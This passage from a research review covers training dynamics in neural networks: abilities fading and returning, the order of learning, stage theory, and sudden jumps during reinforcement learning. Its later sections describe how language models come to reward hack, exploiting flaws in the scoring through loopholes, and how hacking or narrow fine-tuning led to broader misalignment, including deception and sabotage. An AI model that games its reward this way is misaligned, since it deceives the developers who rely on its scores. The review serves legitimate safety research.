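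Fading does not always require shared circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) studied the regression task with kernel machines, which combine fixed features and develop no internal circuits. According to the paper's theory, a kernel machine first learns the average of the training tasks, then a cubic approximation close to the general solution, and finally finer corrections that pull its answers towards the nearest training task. On this view, the general solution is an unfinished version of the specialized one. Experiments matched the theory up to 50,000 examples, and the curves beyond that are predictions.

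Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorization in transformers by changing the statistics of the training tasks but not their number, so the number of tasks is not the only factor. The trade-off seems the better general account because it covers several tasks and doesn't depend on a particular circuit. Coopetition explains more about the one network whose internals researchers have examined, including which layer changed and how to stop the change.

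### A language model that lost a skill

The experiments above use small networks and artificial data, but there is some evidence of a similar loss in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured induction in public Pythia checkpoints, using the highest prefix-matching score of any attention head. In the 70-million-parameter model, the score reached 0.93 early in training and fell to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Howe calls that point late in training, although it is less than a quarter of the way through the full run.

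This is one run of a very small model, and the cause of the drop in score is unknown. The head may have taken on another role, as many heads did in Yin and Steinhardt's study. The run shows that an induction head can weaken in a real language model, but not that in-weights learning replaced it.

Some abilities fade and then return. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked how accurately Pythia-160M, during training, chose between two names to complete a sentence. Accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on ordinary text dropped steadily from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

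### What a test at the end of training can miss

If a finished model fails a test of an ability, the ability may never have formed, or it may have formed and then faded during training. Only tests on earlier checkpoints can distinguish these cases. Even if an earlier checkpoint passes the test, the finished model may fail it.

The disappearance of in-context learning also didn't show up in the training loss, which kept falling. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that developers might not notice when an ability disappears this way, and that it may sometimes be better to stop training early even though the loss is still improving. To do so, they would need to know which ability to watch and have a test that isolates it. In the character task, a test on ordinary inputs would have shown no problem, because the model could answer them just as well from memorized labels.

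The choice of test also affects how early the decline shows. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, accuracy had not visibly dropped on the 0-and-1 test but was already falling on a flipped test, in which the context contradicts the memorized labels. A test that puts the two strategies in conflict can reveal a shift while the network is still able to use both.

An ability that has faded may also be easy to recover. In the two-layer network, the second layer still supported in-context learning at the end of training, and a new first layer quickly learned to use it. A failed test at the end of training is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after a little more training on different data.

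## The order of learning in networks and in children

Psychologists debated whether children develop in stages long before transformers existed. Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops through a series of stages, each with its own way of reasoning. A child at the preoperational stage may believe that pouring water into a taller glass makes more water, but by the concrete operational stage the child knows that the amount stays the same.

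According to van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, Piaget and his colleagues in Geneva used five criteria for accepting a stage, including that the stages always come in the same order. Later psychologists added that moving between stages means a major reorganization of thought, which should appear as a sudden change. A network can meet either condition without the other. Two networks can also learn the same things in the same order at very different speeds.

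### Networks that learn the same examples first

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each copy started from different random weights and saw the images in a different order. At many points in training, the researchers counted how many of the 27 networks labelled each image correctly.

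Within a few passes through the data, the number of networks that were right about each image clustered near 0 and 27. If each network were right about half of the images and the networks had learned independently, about 13 or 14 of them would be right about a typical image, and almost no image would have all 27 right. If they had learned in exactly the same order, all 27 would be right about the same half of the images and none about the rest. As training continued, images moved from the low cluster to the high one, most of them quickly. The networks also tended to give the same wrong labels.

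To compare different kinds of network, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of networks that labelled it correctly, averaged over training. Images that the networks learn early have high scores. The table shows how strongly the scores from two groups of learners correlate. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten classes. AdaBoost is a non-neural method that improves by adding simple classifiers one after another.

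| Learners compared | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| A small VGG network and AdaBoost on raw pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| A small VGG network and AdaBoost on features from a trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

AlexNet, an older and weaker network, reaches about 55% accuracy, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. Because the two learn at different speeds, the researchers compared them at points when they were equally accurate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others. The architecture therefore changed the speed of learning and the final accuracy, but had little effect on the order in which images were learned.

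The low correlations with AdaBoost show that images that are easy for networks are not necessarily easy for every learner. The order also depends on the data. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, so that the networks could only memorize them, each network learned the images in a different order. The shared order also disappeared when networks had to separate points from two largely overlapping clouds. In the 16-bit parity task of Baherwani and colleagues, where every output bit followed the same kind of rule, the order varied with the starting weights. A shared order seems to arise only when some things in the data are clearly easier to learn than others.

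Hacohen and colleagues could not explain what makes an image easy. They found that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another, so its difficulty does not depend on the image alone.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Part of the explanation may be that networks first pick up simple statistical differences between classes. The simplest is a difference in the average image, for example if photographs of ships are bluer than photographs of deer. The next is a difference in covariance, which describes which pixels tend to be bright or dark together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels, and whether an image is recognizable as a ship depends heavily on them.

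In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt tested the claim in their title by making three artificial copies of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet18 classifier on the original and on each copy, from the same starting weights each time, and tested each trained network on real images.

| Training images | What they preserve | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
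|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian distribution per class | Mean and covariance only | About 50 |
| Images from one generative network per class | Some higher-order statistics | About 1,000 |
| Images from a large diffusion model | More of the higher-order statistics | About 2,000 |

The Gaussian images look like coloured noise, yet for 50 steps they were as useful for training as photographs. The network therefore seems to use little besides means and covariances during that time.

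Refinetti and colleagues could follow the same progression mathematically in a single neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first turn towards

w ∝ m₊ − m₋

where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. They then turn towards

w ∝ C⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

where C is the covariance within the classes. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs both differ by 1 between the classes, but their variances within a class are 1 and 4. The neuron first weights the inputs equally and later gives the noisier one only a quarter of the weight. Higher-order statistics then push it towards the best solution. Throughout this process, the neuron separates the classes with a straight line. It does not learn a more complicated kind of function, but it uses more complicated information about the data to place the line.

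Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they changed an image from one CIFAR-10 class so that its mean and covariance matched those of another class. After 1,024 steps, one network assigned more than 40% of these images to the new class, compared with 10% expected from guessing, although the images still showed the original object. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. They lost this ability later as they began to rely on higher-order statistics.

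Belrose and colleagues prove that the matching statistics for text are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, triples and so on. They generated random text with the same token or pair frequencies as the Pythia models' training data and measured the models' loss on it at each checkpoint. The loss reached a low point on the single-token text first and then on the pair text, both between steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict real language. It fell again later, when the models seem to have learned to infer an unfamiliar text's statistics from the text itself.

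This order held across up to ten random seeds per model size, and the choice of seed had very little effect on the curves. Lengthening the learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change their shape either, so the learning-rate schedule is an unlikely cause. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models (2026)* extends the result to networks that generate images, which also learn relations between pairs of pixels before more complex ones.

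These experiments give stronger evidence for the order of learning than for its cause. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study training as well as finished models, points out that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first. Simple patterns would then come early because they happen to be common in nature or in the data people collect. The deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues fit this explanation, since they learn modes in order of strength, regardless of their complexity. Testing whether simplicity or frequency determines the order would require data in which a complex pattern is much stronger than the simple ones.

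### Order and timing in language models

A language model first learns the frequencies of tokens and pairs, and then develops other abilities. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four simple abilities through the training of Pythia models. Two of these were completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

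The researchers searched each checkpoint of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. Circuits for the name task contain attention heads that copy the right name and heads that make already repeated tokens less likely. The circuit for the year task contains heads that recognize a sequence and favour its next member, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". In models of very different sizes, such heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens, at about the same time as the abilities they support.

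On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while models with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the speed at which the specialized heads form may limit how fast models learn the task.

After the ability had appeared, a head could partly or completely stop performing its function while another head took it over. But the overall method for the name task stayed the same, so the sequence of methods may be more stable than the parts that carry them out.

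The evidence for this agreement in timing is limited, as is usual with Pythia's main suite, because the window contains only a few checkpoints and all the models were trained on the same data in the same order.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, removed the problem of shared data order at the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They produced Pythia's repeated runs, ten for each size, which differ in the mix of texts in each batch as well as in their starting weights. To compare the runs, they summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for dividing a sequence into a small number of states, then assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The table gives the average step at which a run changed state, with the spread across runs. It leaves out two abnormal runs of the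 largest model.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
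| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In models with up to 160 million parameters, runs of the same size go through the changes in nearly the same order and at nearly the same steps. Across sizes, the order is more consistent than the timing, since the second change comes at step 18,000 in one size and step 42,000 in another. At 410 million parameters, the timing is erratic even among runs of the same size. The two abnormal runs at that size also returned to an earlier state, and their accuracy dropped sharply. The other 48 runs went through the states in sequence.

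The changes of state are poor evidence that the models changed abruptly, because the method used five states for every run and would also have divided a gradually changing run into segments. Some of the shared timing may come from the learning-rate schedule, which was the same for every run. The models' internal representations changed at a rate that roughly followed that schedule and peaked near step 2,000, when the warm-up ended.

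Agreement between answers can mislead too. van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that different runs gave to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between runs (κ) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as on questions with four equally popular options, these values mean that two runs give the same answer 77.5% and 62.5% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers. High agreement at one checkpoint therefore does not show that runs have learned the same thing. Comparisons of what they get right over time, like those of Hacohen and colleagues, are better evidence of a shared order of learning.

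Order also holds fairly well for more advanced skills, as Liu, Sun and colleagues found in their survey of four model families.

### What counts as a jump

Fixed order is the easier of the two conditions to check. For abruptness, van der Maas and Molenaar turned to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a small, smooth change in a system's conditions can make its behaviour jump. Their main example is the cusp. Let Z be the behaviour, such as a child's score, and let X and Y be two conditions that control it. The behaviour settles where the function

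V(Z) = ¼Z⁴ − ½YZ² − XZ

has a minimum, which requires

Z³ − YZ − X = 0

If Y is −3, this equation has one solution for every X, and Z rises smoothly as X rises. If Y is 3, it has three solutions when X is between −2 and 2, of which the lowest and highest are stable and the middle one is unstable. As X rises slowly from −3, Z stays on the low branch until X reaches 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. If X falls again, Z stays on the high branch until X reaches −2, then drops from 1 to −2.

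The example leads to four signs of a true discontinuity:

- **Bimodality:** at the same X, some learners are on the low branch and others on the high one.
- **Inaccessibility:** almost none are in between.
- **Hysteresis:** the jump up and the jump down happen at different values of X.
- **Divergence:** a tiny initial difference grows into a large one. If X is 0.01 in one case and −0.01 in another, raising Y from 0 to 3 sends Z to about 1.7 and −1.7.

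Van der Maas and Molenaar count a jump in a child's behaviour as a stage transition only if the conditions change smoothly, so a change caused by entering a new school would not qualify. The jump can take some time, as boiling does. Psychologists had found evidence for several signs of a transition in children, but had seldom tested for more than one at a time.

The balance scale is one of the best-known tasks for such tests. Children see weights at various distances from the middle of a beam and predict which side will go down. The right method is to multiply each weight by its distance and add the products on each side. If three equal weights hang at distance 2 on the left and two hang at distance 4 on the right, the totals are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down. Someone who compares only the weights would say left. The psychologist Robert Siegler described children's progress on this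 task as a series of rules, and a child's answers to well-chosen problems can show which rule the child is using.

In 1989, James McClelland trained a parallel distributed processing (PDP) network, a type of neural network, on the same problems to show that gradual learning could account for this kind of development. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated his simulations and a later version by McClelland and Jenkins. Using tests based on catastrophe theory, they found no evidence of stage transitions in the network's performance.

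Raijmakers and colleagues also trained networks on a discrimination-shift task, in which the correct way of sorting objects changes partway through. The networks behaved as if they had linked particular inputs to particular responses, with no sign of a general rule. Raijmakers and colleagues concluded that PDP networks could not reproduce the positive results of similar tests on children. In 2001, Jansen and van der Maas strengthened the contrast between children and networks by reporting that children's move from Rule I to Rule II on the balance scale is a true discontinuity.

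The 1996 result covers a small network on one task and does not rule out abrupt transitions in other networks. But it raises the question of whether sudden rises in those networks are discontinuities. A deep linear network shows long plateaus and sudden rises, yet for given data each mode has only one stable value, its strength s. If s changes smoothly, so does that value. The network rises suddenly because it takes a long time to leave an unstable point, and it has no second stable state. By the standard of van der Maas and Molenaar, this is a spurt without a discontinuity.

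Bimodal scores alone would not distinguish a cusp from a plateau followed by a rise. If each network in a large group spends most of its time on the plateau or after the rise, then at a random moment most scores will be near one end or the other and few in the middle, much as the cusp predicts. Testing for hysteresis is stricter, but the experimenter has to change the conditions in both directions, which is easier with networks than with children.

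The attention layer that Cui, Behrens and colleagues analysed is closer to a cusp, because its positional and semantic solutions both exist over a range of data sizes. A network could therefore remain in one solution after the other has become better. Experimenters could look for hysteresis by adding training data in steps and then removing it.

### Broad categories before narrow ones

The deep linear network nevertheless reproduces other features of children's development well. Infants generally distinguish broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. Saxe and colleagues (2018) derive this order from the way categories are nested. They generated artificial items with a model of evolution, in which each feature passes down a family tree and occasionally changes along a branch, so items that separated recently share more features. In such data, the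 modes follow the branches of the tree. The modes for broader distinctions are stronger because they account for more of the variation across items, so the network learns them first.

The same mechanism produces temporary false beliefs. Children sometimes say things that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Suppose a network learns about the canary, salmon, oak and rose from the earlier example. All four can grow, the animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. The strengths of the first three distinctions are then in the ratio 2.6 to 1.7 to 1. The table shows how strongly the network predicts that each item can fly, assuming it finishes learning each distinction before starting the next.

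| What the network has learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals versus plants, as well | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Canary versus salmon, as well | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a network has learned the category of animals but not the distinction between birds and fish, its output for "salmon can fly" is about halfway between false and true. This mistake comes with a better prediction for the canary, so the network's total error still falls. A network with a single weight matrix does not make this mistake, because it learns all the distinctions at the same relative speed, so the contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5 for the salmon always cancel out.

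Some categories may never form at all. Take a category of K items that share F features, in a world of N items and M features. Each of these features occurs with probability p in the category's members and with probability q elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) · KF / √(NM)

and show that the network does not learn the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items with 40 shared features has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. One of 30 items with 30 shared features has a coherence of 0.71 and is not.

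One objection to the broad-to-fine order is that people usually learn the name "bird", a middle-level category, before "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tasks usually involve older children, while that order describes what infants distinguish before they can talk. They also show that the middle level can be strongest if its categories are unusually different from one another.

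This reply makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can then fit either order, depending on the statistics of the child's surroundings. A strong test would be to measure those statistics first and then predict the order. The published comparison is qualitative. Unlike any infant, the network also receives a label and a list of properties for every item.

### Language models beside children

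Language allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can test networks and children on similar skills. Children learn to tell speech sounds apart before they build up a vocabulary, and they master complex sentences last. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson (2023) compared the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. Like the children, the models learned linguistic skills in a consistent order, but only some of the stages were the same in both.

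The skills that the models mastered last had been improving since the first training steps. This does not fit a strict stage theory, in which one ability starts to improve only after another has developed. A fixed order can arise without stages. Suppose that accuracy on two skills starts at 50% and approaches 100% exponentially, but ten times faster for one than for the other. Accuracy on the faster skill reaches 80% ten times sooner in every run, although both curves are smooth and start rising together. Evanson's results therefore support the condition of fixed order, but the parallel improvement counts against abrupt change in the skills tested.

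The inputs also differ. GPT-2 reads text already split into tokens, so it has no equivalent of children's learning to distinguish speech sounds. Where the orders agree, the language itself may be the cause. Certain words and short sentences are frequent in the input of both children and networks, and a learner that picks up frequent patterns first would follow a similar path whatever its internal workings.

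Children also learn language through their bodies and other people. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a child needs to share a space with the people speaking, and each stage of development brings new ways of perceiving and acting on the world, which change how the child understands and produces language. In ordinary language model training, by contrast, the architecture stays fixed and the text comes from the same shuffled mixture throughout. A new physical or social ability may therefore cause a sudden change in a child's speech, but a sudden change in a network has to come from the training process itself.

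Language models train on far more language than children hear. The primer estimates that children have heard only a few million words when they begin to speak at about 12 months. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens in a single training step, so all the language an infant has heard by then would fill only two or three steps. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the models began to answer test questions better than chance only at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens.

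## Abrupt changes during reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Most networks in the previous sections learned from data that already contained the right output, such as the next token or an image's label. After this initial training, developers usually train a language model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. Both can change a model's behaviour within a few dozen or a few hundred training steps.

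### Why a pass-or-fail reward can stall learning

To train a model to reason about programming problems, a developer lets it attempt each problem several times. Each attempt is a rollout. A checker runs the resulting program on a set of tests and returns a reward, often 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares the rollouts on the same problem. In the notation of Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's *SimHack* (2026), rollout r contributes a signal of roughly

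aᵣ = (qᵣ − μ) / σ

where qᵣ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes rollouts with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its signal is 3.87 and that of each failure is −0.26. If all 16 fail, every signal is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem, however close some of the attempts came.

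Learning can stay slow even when some attempts succeed. Suppose that a single number z sets the chance of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that training raises z at a speed equal to the slope of p. That slope is p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is nearly dp/dt = p², the equation that described how the units of quadratic networks become active one at a time. Starting from p = 0.001, the success rate takes about 905 time units to reach 1%, 1,000 to reach 10% and 1,026 to reach 90%. Starting from 0.0001 makes the wait about ten times as long, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes the same time. A model that starts at exactly zero never improves. Real runs also depend on luck, because many steps may pass without a success.

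### Programming problems that stay unsolved for hundreds of steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems for studying such plateaus. In one family, the model writes programs in a small language that the researchers derived from an old puzzle game. Each program must accept robots whose coloured tape contains a given pattern. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. The researchers then trained it in three ways, with 768 rollouts per step.

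| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Partial score rises for about 100 steps, then stalls; fewer than 0.01% of programs pass every test |
| Share of tests passed, then all or nothing | Fewer than 1% of programs pass every test for about 450 more steps, then a jump to near-perfect accuracy |

Partial credit got the model to occasionally write a complete solution. The stricter reward then distinguished those solutions from near misses. The jump came hundreds of steps after the switch to the stricter reward, and nothing in the training changed when it happened.

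Two further experiments support the idea that the plateau lasted because successes were rare. When Sun and colleagues stored successful solutions and added them to later batches, the jump came earlier, although the model then converged more slowly. Showing the model which tests its program had failed and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but made training less stable.

Earlier training could replace partial credit, but only if it was related to the target task. Models first trained to match repeated colour patterns went on to master the task, while those first trained to read the colours as binary numbers, which was about equally hard, stayed at a low success rate.

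It is not possible to tell from a flat curve whether a jump will follow. On a harder family from the same puzzle game, the partial score rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed every test. By the researchers' figures, a run of 1,000 steps takes about three days on 16 graphics processors, so the 450-step plateau lasted about a day and a third. A developer who stopped on the first day would have seen no difference between the two families.

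A warm-up is unnecessary if the model already succeeds occasionally. In a second task, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it could solve a few of the basic problems from the start. With only the pass-or-fail reward, its success rate stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200.

Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but in the grokking that Power and colleagues described, only success on unseen examples came late. Here, even the success rate on the training problems stays flat and then jumps. The cause seems to be the long search for a first success, and the model has no memorized solution to replace.

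### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known claim of a sudden change in reinforcement learning concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in early 2025 directly from a base model, a model that has only learned to predict text. The company's paper includes a solution in which an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

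A single solution shows that the model could do this at one checkpoint, but not that it had just learned to. DeepSeek's later article in *Nature* reported a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait", but the model's accuracy on competition mathematics climbed over much of the run. The model therefore didn't learn to solve the problems at the moment its use of reflective words increased. Word counts also don't show whether the reflection corrected any mistakes.

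In a 2025 pilot study, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that base models already wrote reflective passages before any reinforcement learning, and that many of these passages did not lead to a correct answer. This suggests that training made an existing behavior more common. Such an increase can still look abrupt. In the simplified equation above, p rises from 10% to 90% in under 3% of the total time.

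### How shortcuts take over

The same process can amplify behaviour that the developer does not want. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to compressing everything the developer cares about into one score. A pass-or-fail check tests only the outcome, so a sound solution and a shortcut can earn the same reward.

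In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on a task with a known flaw, and only two learned to exploit it. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not exploited the flaw on examples that included some hacks. These models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but all of them learned to hack within 100 steps, and two reached peak rates of 80 to 90%. In the three small models, hacking began earlier when hacks made up a larger share of the examples, and a share of 5% was enough in most cases.

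The amount of hacking that a model has seen or tries at the start only partly explains when hacking takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva recorded 325 runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems that had one of two loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked, which shows when hacking took over but not how suddenly. Some models that hacked more at the start reached this point later than models that hacked less. The onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

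The GRPO signal may explain why the circumstances matter so much. If one of 16 rollouts hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack gets the full signal of 3.87. If the other 15 solve the problem honestly, all rewards are equal and the hack gets no signal. Hacking therefore spreads fastest on problems that the model can rarely solve. This agrees with the researchers' explanation of why training on easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. That ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when honest solutions are rarer and compete less with hacks.

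More rollouts per problem also made hacking start earlier. If a model hacks in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 15% among 16 rollouts and 47% among 64. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two settings in which hacking never appeared, and attributes this to how rarely the models produced the behaviour that would have exploited the scoring. The paper leaves open whether much longer training would have changed the result.

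A shortcut's initial frequency is also a poor guide to whether it will spread. In one of Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's two environments, faulty programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common before training. Programs written only to fit those tests were much rarer but eventually dominated.

The researchers tested their account with a simulator that contains no neural network. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome, repeatedly drawing a batch of rollouts and updating the probabilities. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight unseen training setups of the larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup. This is good evidence that outcomes reinforcing one another can produce the takeover. But the simulator used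 the same pool of problems and needed a detector that recognized the hacks.

### Broader misalignment after hacking

A model that learns to reward hack may also begin to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to reward hack in programming environments from the company's production training. Scores on tests of broader misalignment, including deception and sabotage, rose sharply at about the point when the models learned to hack.

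Preventing the hacking reduced this broader misalignment, and so did more varied safety training. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable also reduced it substantially, even though they still hacked. So hacking does not lead to broader misalignment by itself, and what the models have learned to associate with hacking seems to matter.

Other experiments found a weaker link between hacking and misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on examples of hacking. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though it may have missed subtler effects. Differences in training and tests may explain why Anthropic got a different result, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which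 factor matters most.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can also make it broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy. Two of the 12 open models met this standard with both random seeds, and three more with only one. The table shows the two consistent models. Each run had 40 steps.

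| Model | Seed | Last step without detectable misalignment | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75% |

In the first of these runs, the difference between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. The seven runs that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before they did so. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the damage. But the method finds the last checkpoint at which a statistical test detects no difference, so a slow decline could have begun earlier.

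The delay also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. The test questions about harm and safety are close in content to bad medical advice and further from insecure code, so learning the medical task was nearly the same as failing the test.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment emerged more gradually in most of their experiments with Qwen and Phi-4 models. It increased smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce much better-behaved models at the same loss.

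The two results are compatible. In some of the runs of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so a quantity that follows the loss smoothly would also change quickly when plotted against steps. A model's task score can also reach its ceiling while its loss is still falling, and misalignment would then seem to begin after the model had finished learning the task.

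An apparent jump can also be an artifact of the training examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again.

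### Whether the inside of the model changes gradually

Nanda and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in accuracy on modular addition followed thousands of epochs of gradual change inside the network. There is much less evidence of this kind for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Researchers have seen gradual change in the partial score on DELTA problems and in how misalignment follows the loss, but both are measurements of the model's outputs rather than its internals.

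Arnold and Lörch split the change in a model's answers during narrow fine-tuning into separate kinds. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that the loss of alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and came last, after shifts in style and persona had peaked. This evidence again comes from the model's answers and doesn't show what happened in the weights.

Turner and colleagues looked at the weights directly and reported a sharp transition. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the rest of the model stayed fixed. With an adapter simple enough to amount to a single direction, one can check whether that direction turns during training. If v(t) is the adapter's weight vector at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

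v(t − 5) − v(t)  and  v(t + 5) − v(t)

A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1.

Rao and colleagues followed the same approach and found a peak at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. A turn in the weights is therefore not a reliable sign of misalignment in general. However, they tested behaviour with 400 answers every 25 steps, which was too coarse to show exactly when a sudden change happened.

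In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report sharp rotations in runs where the model hacks its reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole, and its reward rose to about 0.9 in roughly 50 steps. Its true score, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51 and fell to 0 by the end of the second pass through the data.

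The researchers compared the main direction of the weight changes at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking, where it was sometimes below 0.1 in the least similar layers. Hacking became dominant between those two checkpoints, so the comparison cannot show whether the direction changed before, during or after the behaviour did, or whether it changed suddenly.

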